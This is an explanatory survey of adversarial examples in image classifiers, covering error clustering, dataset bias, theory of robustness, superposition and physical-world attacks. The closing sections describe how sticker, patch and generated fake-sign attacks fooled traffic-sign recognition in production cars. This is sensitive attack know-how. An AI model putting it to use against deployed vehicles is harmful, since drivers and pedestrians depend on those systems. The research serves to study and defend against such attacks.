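The five best models averaged about 97% correct on a single try and 85.8% correct on all 16 tries. If their errors had fallen at random, the second figure would have been about 60%, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. Different models also tend to fail on the same questions. In one family of questions about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant. Models got that variant wrong in 78 of 108 tries, and got the other three wrong 11 times in total. A test with only one of those three variants would have missed this small blind spot.

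Visual perception errors, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects, made up 73% of the wrong answers. Extra reasoning did little to prevent them. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon, its strict score fell by 42.4 points on mathematics and algorithms but by only 3.1 on vision.

People working without tools answered 90.8% of the original questions in the final set correctly, and the leading models score higher on a single try. But people did best on the visual questions, where the models did worst. The study measured only the models' answers, so it is unclear how many of their errors come from gaps in training data.

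### Unequal coverage and unequal errors

Datasets can also cover some groups of people much better than others. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru found that two existing sets of face photographs consisted of about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned people. They built a more balanced set from pictures of members of parliament in three African and three European countries, and used it to test three commercial systems that classified faces as male or female. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women, but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. An overall accuracy figure on a mostly light-skinned test set would have hidden most of this difference.

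Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The three companies had cut their error rates for darker-skinned women by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. The three companies' quick improvement suggests that their original systems' errors were avoidable. The companies' training data were not public, though, so the audits couldn't establish how much of the gap came from missing photographs.

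Robust accuracy also varies between classes. In *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020), Xu, Liu and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples. Its clean accuracy was 93% for cars and 65% for cats, and its robust accuracy was 67% for cars and 17% for cats. CIFAR-10 has as many cats as cars, so missing images can't explain the gap. Some classes are harder to separate from their neighbours, and cats resemble dogs much more than cars resemble any class except trucks. In *Fairness Through Robustness* (2020), Nanda and colleagues found that face photographs of some demographic groups were closer on average to the boundary with another class, so smaller changes could alter the label the classifier gave them.

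### How much more data would help

Adding missing cases to the training data can greatly reduce errors on those cases, but the benefit may not extend far beyond them. Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet on error-causing poses of their 30 objects. Its error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but was still 89.2% on seven other 3D models from the same classes. The network had learned to recognize those particular objects from every side, but had learned very little about how rotation changes the appearance of other objects in the same classes.

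More photographs of the usual kind also brought limited gains. Pretraining a ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with about ten times as many images raised its ImageNet-A accuracy from 2.17% to 11.41%. Barbu and colleagues retrained only the last layer of ResNet-152 with 64 ObjectNet photographs per class, and accuracy on the classes ObjectNet shares with ImageNet rose from 29% to 50%. Retraining more layers might have helped more.

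For small perturbations, there is a mathematical reason to expect a need for more data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, analysed an artificial task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Each image is

x = yθ + noise,

where θ is a fixed pattern of d numbers, and the noise is normally distributed and independent at each pixel. The learner has to estimate θ from labelled examples.

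Suppose an image has 3,072 values, θ is +1 or −1 at each of them, and the noise has a standard deviation of 3.7. A learner with a single training image can multiply it by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. About 39% of the weights will have the wrong sign. On new images, the weights with the right sign still usually contribute more to the total than those with the wrong sign, so the error rate is about 0.01%.

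An attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can exploit every weight, including the wrong ones, and raise the error rate to about 98%. Averaging more examples brings the weights closer to θ, which lowers the error rate under attack to about 14% with four examples and about 0.02% with ten. The classifier was already almost perfect on ordinary images, but it needed several times more data to resist attack.

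Schmidt and colleagues proved that the number of examples needed grows in this way for every possible learning method. When the noise is at the level where one example is just enough for ordinary accuracy, a robust classifier needs about

n ≈ ε²√d

examples, apart from a constant and a factor that depends on the logarithm of d. For a fixed budget, the extra requirement therefore grows with the square root of the number of pixel values. The square root of 3,072 is about 55, but the unknown constants mean that we can't conclude that CIFAR-10 needs 55 times more images.

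Real networks show a similar gap. Schmidt and colleagues adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 until it resisted attacks on nearly all its training images. On new images, its accuracy was only 47% under attack, compared with about 87% without an attack. Training on extra or synthetic images improves accuracy under attack, by amounts given in a later section.

The square-root rule depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied images whose values are all either −1 or +1. A classifier can remove any change smaller than 1 from these images by rounding each value to the nearer of the two, so it needs no more examples for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. MNIST digits are almost pure black and white, which helps explain why researchers made progress on MNIST long before they did on CIFAR-10.

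### The same pictures with different pixel values

*On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui and colleagues, 2019) describes two tasks that are equally easy without an attacker, in that a perfect classifier exists for each. In both tasks, every pixel value is a random number between 0 and 1. In the first, the label depends on whether the first value is above one half. In the second, it depends on whether the average of all the values is above one half.

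Suppose each image has 3,072 values and an attacker can change each value by up to 8/255. In the first task, the attacker can flip the label only when the first value is within 8/255 of one half, which is true of about 6% of images. In the second task, nearly every image is vulnerable, because the average of the 3,072 random values is almost always within 0.02 of one half and the attacker can shift it by 0.03. More training data would not help, because the classifier already labels every unaltered image correctly.

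Ding and colleagues then altered real datasets without changing what the pictures show. They smoothed the edges of MNIST digits and pushed the pixel values of CIFAR-10 photographs towards 0 and 1, which makes the colours more saturated. They trained and tested new networks on each version. Clean accuracy after ordinary training was about the same across versions, but robust accuracy after adversarial training varied widely. Even a change in brightness, such as different lighting might cause, affected robust accuracy.

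Rounding MNIST pixels to pure black or white made an especially large difference. A training method that proves robustness for each image failed to rule out a successful attack on 37.70% of the original test digits, compared with 3.00% of the rounded ones.

Part of the explanation may be that saturation moves pixel values further apart, so a fixed ε of 8/255 is a smaller share of the contrast in the picture. Ding and colleagues examined the distance between classes and several other possible causes, but none fully accounted for the results. Robust accuracy on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to robust accuracy on another, even when the pictures look alike to a person.

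*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) reviews 77 papers on how data affect robustness. The papers link robustness to having more examples, fewer dimensions, wider separation between classes and fewer wrong labels. These properties are hard to change one at a time. Reducing dimensions, for example, also removes information that separates the classes. The papers also report that adversarial examples are common where data are sparse, as the missing-data explanation predicts. Most of the proofs in these papers assume much simpler data than photographs.

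### Errors in random noise

Rare errors and tiny adversarial changes may be closely related. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that if a network sometimes misclassifies noisy copies of an image, we should expect it to misclassify some images very close to the original.

Suppose someone adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and the network mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies. If the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, its L2 distance from the original image is

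−σ Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For an error rate of 1%, this is 2.33σ. With σ = 0.1, the nearest error is only about 0.23 away. In a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the noise itself typically has a length of about 52, more than 200 times as much. Most of that length runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect on the label.

Real boundaries aren't flat, but Ford and colleagues found the nearest errors at roughly the distance the formula predicts. This makes small adversarial changes less mysterious, since a network with a modest error rate in noise would need an unusually shaped boundary to avoid them. Robustness is also demanding, because keeping a flat boundary at a distance of 1 from the image would require an error rate below one in 10²³ in the same noise, which no one could check by sampling noisy images.

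## Why so many images lie close to a wrong answer

Ford and colleagues' formula gives the distance to the nearest error for a network that sometimes fails in noise. It doesn't explain why an attacker can usually reach whichever wrong label they choose, or why this is true of networks trained on very different data. Researchers have proposed two explanations that don't depend on a particular bias in the training set. The geometric explanation is that each class may take up so much of the space of possible images that every image is near every class. The other is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap and interfere.

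### How much of image space a class fills

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class c:

{ x ∈ [0, 1]ᴰ : p(c | x) > 0.9 }.

Here D is the number of pixel values and p(c | x) is the probability the network gives to class c. Nobody can list such a set, so the researchers drew samples from it:

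1. Start with an image in which every value is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Change the values slightly in the direction that raises the log-probability of class c.
3. Clip any value outside the range from 0 to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probability of class c exceeds 0.9.

This is much like a targeted PGD attack, but it starts from noise and has no perturbation budget.

They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread over. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the samples along their principal directions:

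(Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ².

If the samples vary equally in three directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 3. If the variances in those three directions are 10, 1 and 1, the ratio is about 1.4, because most of the variation is in one direction.

As a check, they also estimated the dimension from each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. On a line, the second neighbour is typically twice as far as the nearest. In 10 dimensions it is only about 7% farther, and in 500 dimensions about 0.1%. This method underestimates high dimensions unless it has an enormous number of samples, so its results for networks are lower limits.

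The table gives the participation ratios. The figures for photographs come from real pictures of the same classes.

| Network | Pixel values per image | Dimensions of the network's set | Dimensions of real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 network | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| Most robust CIFAR-10 networks | 3,072 | about 250 | about 10 |
| Ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |
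| CLIP, descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 |
| CLIP, a string of random letters | 150,528 | over 135,000 | – |

On the neighbour measure, the sets for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network (the undefended one from the RobustBench leaderboard) had at least 500 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because volume usually grows exponentially with dimension. If each dimension allowed just two distinguishable settings, 10 dimensions would give 1,024 images, and 3,060 dimensions would give a number of images with 922 digits.

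For CLIP, the researchers collected images whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.6 with the text's vector. This threshold is high, since real photographs usually reach only about 0.3 with a simple description and random noise reaches about 0.25. The set for the string "kjdbfkw hsafj asjf gjkbg" was as large as those for the real descriptions, and the samples for both looked like noise. A bias in the captions seems unlikely to have linked so many images to that string, so the size of the set more likely comes from how the network turns pixels into vectors.

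The comparison with people is less direct, because the researchers searched for images that the networks would put in a class but used existing photographs to stand in for the images people would put there. People would also recognise a cat in a pencil sketch or a grainy picture, so the images they would call a cat are more varied than the cats in CIFAR-10. The human figure of 10 is therefore too low, though correcting it is unlikely to close the gap with the networks' 3,060.

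### From dimension to distance

Salvatore and colleagues used a simplified model to show why a set with more dimensions should be closer to a random image. They replaced the set with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared L2 distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is then approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is a typical radius of the ellipsoid. The squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1 averages 1/6, so two random CIFAR-10 images are at a squared distance of about 3,072/6 = 512. The ellipsoid extends in d directions, and a point on it can match the random image in those directions if the ellipsoid is wide enough. Only the other D − d directions then contribute. They add about 510 when d is 10, but only 2 when d is 3,060. The remaining part of the formula covers cases where the image is beyond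 the ellipsoid's edge.

When the radii were chosen to resemble an ordinary network's set, the squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for full-dimensional ones. The latter is a distance of about 7, still well above the 1.74 that the usual L∞ budget allows. The ellipsoid model therefore shows how distance depends on dimension, but it does not by itself account for wrong labels within the usual budget.

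Real networks followed the same trend. Among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most of them from RobustBench, those with higher robust accuracy had sets that were lower-dimensional and farther from random noise. The average squared distance from the noise was about 600 for the sets with the fewest dimensions and close to zero for those with the most. Searches that started from photographs gave slightly shorter distances but ranked the networks similarly.

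Some samples from the most robust networks looked like the right object. In a network with 71% robust accuracy, samples for "horse", "dog" and "deer" were recognisable, and the sets for those classes had only 80 to 140 dimensions. Another network reached 43% robust accuracy, but its sets still had about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions and its samples looked like noise. So robustness can improve a great deal before a network's sets come near the dimension of real photographs.

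These results don't establish that high dimension causes the vulnerability. The sampling starts from noise, which spreads over all 3,072 dimensions. If a tiny change can turn any noise image into one the classifier confidently labels "cat", the samples will be almost the same as the starting images and spread over nearly as many dimensions. The short distance would then explain the high dimension, rather than the reverse.

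The threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks usually give only 60% to 70% confidence to photographs they label correctly, so a 90% threshold picks out an unusually small part of the images they assign to a class. None of the 18 networks was trained directly to have lower-dimensional sets. A better test would do this and check whether the networks became harder to attack.

### What impossibility theorems prove

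Some mathematicians have tried to prove that no classifier could avoid the problem. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, considered every possible image of n by n pixels with h colour channels, and any rule for sorting these images into classes. Their theorem covers every class that contains at most half of all possible images. For any positive number c, it shows that less than a share

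2e^(−2c²)

of the images in such a class keep their label under every change to

2 + c√h · n

or fewer values.

For CIFAR-10-sized images, n = 32 and h = 3. Setting the share to 1% makes c about 1.63 and the number of changes 92. An attacker can therefore move more than 99% of the images in the class to another class by changing at most 92 of each image's 3,072 values, or 3%. For a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels, the limit is about 845 values, or 0.3%. The percentage is lower for the larger image because the number of changes grows with the image's width, while the number of values grows with its area.

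The proof treats each image as a point in a network and links any two images that differ in a single value. In such a network, a set that contains no more than half the points has a very large number of neighbours. If many images in a class were more than 92 links from the nearest image outside it, every image within 92 links of them would also belong to the class. There are so many of these surrounding images that the class would have to be larger than it is, so it cannot contain many images that far from its boundary.

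Dai and Gifford also showed that this limit can't be improved much, because a classifier that only checks whether a picture is brighter or darker than average comes within a constant factor of it.

The theorem applies less directly to photographs than its title suggests, because it gives every possible image equal weight. Photographs are such a tiny share of these images that every photograph could be among the exceptions. An earlier theorem by Fawzi and colleagues, which Dai and Gifford discuss, covers more natural images by assuming that a generative model produces them, but the limits it proves depend on that model.

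In the L2 norm, the same theorem and a refinement of it guarantee a successful change of length 3.7 for 99% of a class of CIFAR-10-sized images, but the usual L2 budget is 0.5. As the norm approaches L∞, the size of the guaranteed change approaches 1, the full range of a pixel value. So the theorem doesn't rule out a classifier that resists every attack within the budgets researchers normally use.

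### Why people are not a counterexample

The proof doesn't depend on how a classifier works, so the theorem applies to people too, even though they recognise photographs despite changes that fool a network. Dai and Gifford imagine a person in a room who labels each image that appears on a monitor, while a computer stores the answers and repeats them if an image returns. This setup gives every image a fixed label or leaves it unlabelled, so it is a classifier in the theorem's sense.

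Most images are static, so the person would leave most of them unlabelled. The labelled images then make up less than half of the total, so the theorem applies to them as a group, and changing a few values in nearly any of them can remove its label. Refusing to label static therefore doesn't get around the theorem, because the theorem exempts only the one large class, which here is the unlabelled images.

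This fits ordinary experience because a change to only a few values can be easy to see. A line drawing alters a small share of a picture's pixels but can completely change what the picture shows. Dai and Gifford drew the outline of a parachute over a photograph and over random static, and it is visible in both. The labelled images also include far more than clear photographs. In most of them, a person would only just be able to make out an object, and a small change could easily hide it.

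When someone draws a parachute on a picture, "parachute" becomes a reasonable label, so the altered picture isn't an adversarial example. The theorem proves that every classifier is sensitive to some small changes, but not that it must respond to them wrongly. A network that matched human vision would also be sensitive to line drawings. The unsolved problem is that current networks aren't sensitive to the same changes that matter to people. Dai and Gifford acknowledge that line drawings don't explain their L2 result, because a drawing can be a large change in that norm.

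### Networks that have learned nothing

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* studies convolutional networks with random weights, in which the sign of a single output decides between two classes. It proves that for any fixed image with values between −1 and 1, one gradient step of bounded length changes the class with a probability of at least 95% over the choice of weights. If most of the image's values are not close to zero, the step's length is on the order of the image's length divided by √d, where d is the number of values. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55.

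The proof combines three facts that hold with high probability. The output's absolute value is at most a constant a, its gradient has length at least C, and the gradient changes by at most C/3 within a distance of 2a/C. Suppose a and C are both 1. The output then starts at no more than 1 and falls by at least 2/3 for each unit the attacker moves against the gradient. After 2 units it has fallen by at least 4/3, so it is below zero.

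The theorem shows that small changes can flip the output of a typical network before training begins, so training has to add robustness. These networks have seen no data, so their fragility can't come from shortcuts, missing cases or non-robust features. However, they also have no correct answers to lose, and training could change the geometry completely. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers whose width doesn't grow much from one to the next. It covers smooth activation functions but not the rectified linear units that many classifiers use, although earlier work had proved a similar result for fully connected networks with those units.

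### How small overlaps add up

Superposition is one account of what happens inside a trained network. A layer's activations, the numbers it computes for an image, form a vector h. On a common view, each feature the network has learned, such as fur or a wheel, corresponds to a direction vᵢ of length 1. The vector h is then roughly the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength aᵢ of its feature.

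A layer with 512 activations has room for only 512 directions at right angles to each other. It can hold far more if they are allowed to overlap slightly, which works well as long as only a few features are present in any one image. An ImageNet ResNet-18 has to do something like this, because it computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 activations. When a later layer measures feature j, the result is

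vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ).

The sum is interference from the other features. Suppose 1,000 features share the 512 dimensions and each pair overlaps by 0.05, either positive or negative, which is about what random directions would give. An ordinary photograph that contains ten other features at full strength produces interference of about 0.05 × √10, or 0.16, because the contributions partly cancel. The network can ignore this by treating anything below, say, 0.5 as zero.

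An attacker can instead activate 400 features that each have a positive overlap of 0.05 with feature j, all at a tenth of full strength. The interference is then 400 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 2, so the network responds as if feature j were present at twice its full strength, although the image doesn't contain it. As in the linear argument about pixels, many small contributions add up, but here they come from features. This also suggests that adversarial changes look like noise to people because they contain faint traces of hundreds of unrelated things.

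In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) add that the damage can build up across layers, since false activations in one layer become inputs to the next. They argue that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples, developing a suggestion by Elhage and colleagues (2022).

### Changing the overlap and changing the robustness

To test cause and effect, Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 numbers and reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature was present. When features are rare, they rarely interfere with each other, so the network stores more of them. They then searched for changes to the input, up to 10% of its length, that made the reconstruction worse.

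Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, except that vulnerability temporarily dropped when the networks arranged features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions. When the researchers repeated Elhage and colleagues' version of the experiment, the correlation between vulnerability and the number of features stored per dimension was about 0.99.

Making networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced superposition, so that they represented fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, average interference was twice as high in the ordinary network as in the robust one. Some robust networks were harder to attack than their amount of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of features seems to matter as well as their number.

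Nobody can adjust superposition directly in a full-sized classifier, so Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects it in ResNet-18. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on adversarially trained networks, which Gorton and Lewis took as a sign of less superposition. This evidence is indirect, because activations that vary in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, whether or not the features overlap.

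They also counted how many of these features were active in the network's last stage. The average was 126 for normal images and 351 for images altered by PGD, as one would expect if attacks work by activating many features slightly. But the average was only 128 for images altered by FGSM, so not every attack activates many more features.

### From correlations in the data to an attack

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tried to predict the attacks themselves. They designed an artificial task in which each input value is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. They could therefore recompute the correct label after any change to the input and confirm that a successful attack had caused a real mistake. The network had to compress the evidence into fewer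 numbers than there were classes.

A network that stores evidence for four classes in two numbers shows how this creates errors. The two numbers are the coordinates of a point, and evidence for class A moves the point right, B up, C left and D down. A's score is then the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and B's score is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D. This works well if inputs rarely contain evidence for opposite classes. If an input has evidence of 0.6 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 each for C and D, A scores 0.4 and B scores 0.3, so the network correctly chooses A.

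An attacker who can change each value by 0.04 lowers A and D and raises B and C. The evidence is now 0.56 for A, 0.54 for B, 0.24 for C and 0.16 for D. The correct label is still A, but A's score has fallen to 0.32 and B's has risen to 0.38. Half of this shift came from changing C and D, which are irrelevant to the choice between A and B. A network with a separate number for each class would still have chosen A.

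For an attack from class s to class t within an L2 budget, Stevinson and colleagues proved that the best change is proportional to

Wᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where W is the matrix that compresses the input and wₛ and wₜ are the directions the network uses to score the two classes. They compared this prediction with the changes that PGD found. The cosine similarity was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30, compared with about 0 for random directions. The close match is not surprising, since the network is linear and PGD follows its gradient. The more informative test gave the network as many dimensions as classes. It then stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples.

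The training data affect the attack by determining how the directions are arranged. If evidence for two classes often occurs together, the network makes fewer mistakes when it puts their directions at right angles, so that they don't interfere. The researchers trained networks from different random starting weights on seven classes in two dimensions, using three kinds of data:

| Evidence in the training data | Arrangement of the classes | Attacks that transferred |
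|---|---|---|
| Independent for every class | Different in each network | 5% |
| Linked in pairs of classes | Partly the same | 33% |
| Linked between neighbours around a ring | Nearly identical, apart from rotation | 98% |

Rotating the arrangement doesn't change the best attack, because the angles between the directions stay the same. Correlations in the data determine the arrangement, and the resulting interference determines which attacks work. Two networks trained on similar data therefore end up with similar weaknesses. This could explain why adversarial examples transferred between networks trained on separate halves of MNIST, even if the attacks don't contain patterns that predict the wrong class. Ilyas and colleagues proposed that attacks do contain such patterns, and both accounts can be true. Stevinson and colleagues suggest that a predictive feature might be robust in one arrangement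 and fragile in another.

The researchers then studied vision transformers trained on photographs, adding a narrow layer just before the final layer to limit the number of dimensions available for the classes. They measured how much each attack shifted the scores of classes other than the original and the target, and correlated this with the overlaps between the class directions. The table gives the results for CIFAR-10 with a budget of 2/255.

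| Dimensions before the final layer | Average overlap between classes | Correlation between overlaps and attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

The overlaps predicted the attacks well only when the researchers forced the classes into a very small space. With ten dimensions for ten classes, the correlation was 0.16, yet ordinary CIFAR-10 networks have plenty of room for ten classes and are still easy to fool. Strong weight decay, a common technique that keeps weights small, can also compress the classes without a narrow layer. With it, the activations used only about six dimensions and the correlation rose to 0.79. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the correlation was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

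Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. In image classifiers, they measured only how much the class directions in the final layer overlap. Features in earlier layers may overlap much more, but researchers have to find those features before they can measure how much they overlap.

### Evidence that neurons are less mixed than assumed

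In autumn 2026 several researchers questioned how common superposition is. Much of the original evidence came from neurons, the individual units of a network, that seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued that faults in InceptionV1's design, rather than superposition, had made its later layers hard to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions did not mix unrelated things either. Those versions had one neuron for cars in general where larger versions had several for different kinds of car. Cammarata also estimated that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one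 main job, counting positive and negative activations separately.

Other work on language models suggests the same. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with neurons as with sparse autoencoder features. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons have concise descriptions and behave predictably. Its authors include Lewis, who had argued a year earlier that superposition causes adversarial examples. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases.

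These findings weaken the case that networks mix unrelated concepts everywhere, but they don't rule out the interference an attacker would need. Each neuron can have a clear function even if the vectors that neurons write to overlap. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects this in language models, with clean neurons but compression in the residual stream, the shared vector that every layer reads and adds to. With 1,000 class directions in 512 dimensions, some must overlap however clear each neuron's function is.

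Weak activations matter too, since in the example with 400 features, each was active at only a tenth of its full strength. Cammarata's estimate of 90% is rough and depends partly on how much weak activations count. A neuron that responds mainly to one thing may still respond faintly to others. A rate of 1% in sampled cases describes typical behaviour, but an attacker searches for the worst case.

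There is also disagreement about how far the new results extend. The pseudonymous blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that larger language models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a greater number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest. This finding is about how many neurons take part in a prediction, not whether each neuron has a single function.

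In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) raises a more basic problem for the superposition account, which assumes that a direction keeps the same meaning at any strength. Hewitt found a single vector that made a language model perform four different tasks when added to its activations at four strengths. If image classifiers behave similarly, adding up overlaps between fixed directions would only roughly predict how they respond to an attack.

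Most of this evidence comes from language models, while the experiments on attacks used image classifiers and small artificial networks. Testing Cammarata's redesigned InceptionV1 could connect the two sets of results. If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples and this network has very little of it, the network should be much harder to fool than the original.

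## Attacks on physical objects and deployed systems

The attacks described so far assume the attacker can set the exact pixel values a network receives. An attacker who wants to fool a camera controls only an object in front of it. The camera may see the object from any angle or distance and in any light, and a printer can't reproduce every colour exactly. The attacker also rarely has the weights of a commercial product's network, and the product may do much more with an image than classify it.

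Small computed changes often don't survive these conditions. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed them with a phone. Some still fooled a classifier, but the phone faced the page almost straight on. Other researchers found that a modest change of viewpoint often removed the effect, and some concluded that real systems might not be at risk.

### Optimising for many views at once

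Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed how an attacker can prepare for changing conditions. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), optimises the average result over many simulated views. The attacker chooses a distribution T of transformations t, such as rotations and changes in brightness, and looks for an altered image x′ that maximises

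E_{t∼T} [ log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ].

Here P(y_target | t(x′)) is the probability the network assigns to the attacker's chosen label for the transformed image. The second term penalises visible differences from the original x, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose there are four equally likely views. One altered image gives the target label a probability of 0.99 in the first view and 0.01 in the other three, so its average log-probability is about −3.5. Another gives the target label 0.6 in every view, for an average of about −0.5. The second image scores higher under EOT, and it fools the network in all four views. In practice, the attacker samples new transformations at each step and follows the average gradient.

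For a solid object, x is the colour pattern on its surface, and each transformation renders the object in a random pose. For a given pose, each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of the colours at points on the surface, plus a constant, so the attacker can propagate the gradient back to the pattern. Athalye and colleagues also simulated camera noise, lighting and the colour errors of a 3D printer.

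With access to Inception-v3's weights, they then 3D-printed a turtle designed to be classified as a rifle and a baseball designed to be classified as an espresso. They took 100 photographs of each object from different angles.

| Printed object | Target label | Another wrong label | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball | 59% | 31% | 10% |

The network labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly. When it did not assign the target label to the altered turtle, it often assigned a related one, such as "revolver" or "holster".

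An attack that works under a wider range of conditions generally has to change the object more, so physical attacks are usually visible, unlike the attacks on image files. People could still recognise the turtle, but they could see some of the changes.

### Glasses, patches and stickers

In another early demonstration that became a standard example, Sharif and colleagues (2016) printed eyeglass frames that made a face-recognition network misidentify the wearer as a person they had chosen. They optimised the pattern over a set of photographs of the wearer and restricted it to colours the printer could reproduce. The attack covered only portraits taken from the front.

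In 2017 Brown and colleagues used EOT to design a patch that can be placed in any scene to make the classifier report the attacker's chosen class, whatever other objects are in the picture.

Eykholt and colleagues (2018) attacked road signs with stickers, using a method called RP2 that optimises over photographs of the real sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, give RP2's published success rate as 63.5% against the model used to compute the stickers and 18.9% against other models.

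These results are old, but the sticker method still works on some newer networks. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with two printed bars covering about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Four ordinary classifiers, each shown the sign at four distances, were right in 6 of 16 cases. Versions trained to be more robust were right in 12 of 16. The researchers had computed the bars for other models, so an attacker with access to the robust versions might do better.

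### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled one commercial sign reader in real driving. Success on one product is weak evidence about others, so Wang and colleagues tested four recent car models from best-selling brands in the United States. They used three published methods for hiding a sign from the car, including RP2, and applied each to two substitute models, which gave six attacks. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed-limit signs, so there were 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. They drove past each sign three times, at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park.

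In 28 of the 30 combinations, the attack failed every time. In the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, it succeeded every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests on models the attacker had not used. The method with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed in all ten of its combinations, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial car. Wang and colleagues had to rebuild the attacks because the original code wasn't public, but on research models their versions worked about as well as the originals, or better.

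One likely reason for the failures is that many cars keep detected signs in memory. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, took it away, waited up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment the car might detect it. With ten independent moments and a 90% chance of success at each, the attack would hide the sign only 35% of the time. Even with full access to the model, some attacks that succeeded about 50% to 90% of the time by the usual measure succeeded at most 6.6% of the time when Wang and colleagues took this memory into account.

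Memory can't explain every failure, though, because all six attacks also failed on a car that didn't retain the signs it detected. Two attacks also hid stop signs from another car that did retain them. The failed attacks may simply not have transferred because the commercial networks differed too much from the substitutes.

### Fake signs

The same memory helps an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there. The car stores each detection, so a single false one may be enough. If the attacker had ten independent chances, each with a 10% probability of success, the attack would succeed 65% of the time.

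In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of attack on two production cars. They used an image generator to make pictures that look like advertisements or street art but that a sign detector classifies as traffic signs. On a sunny afternoon, they drove each car past the pictures ten times per set-up. The cars displayed a false 5 km/h limit or a false "children crossing" sign in 97% of runs.

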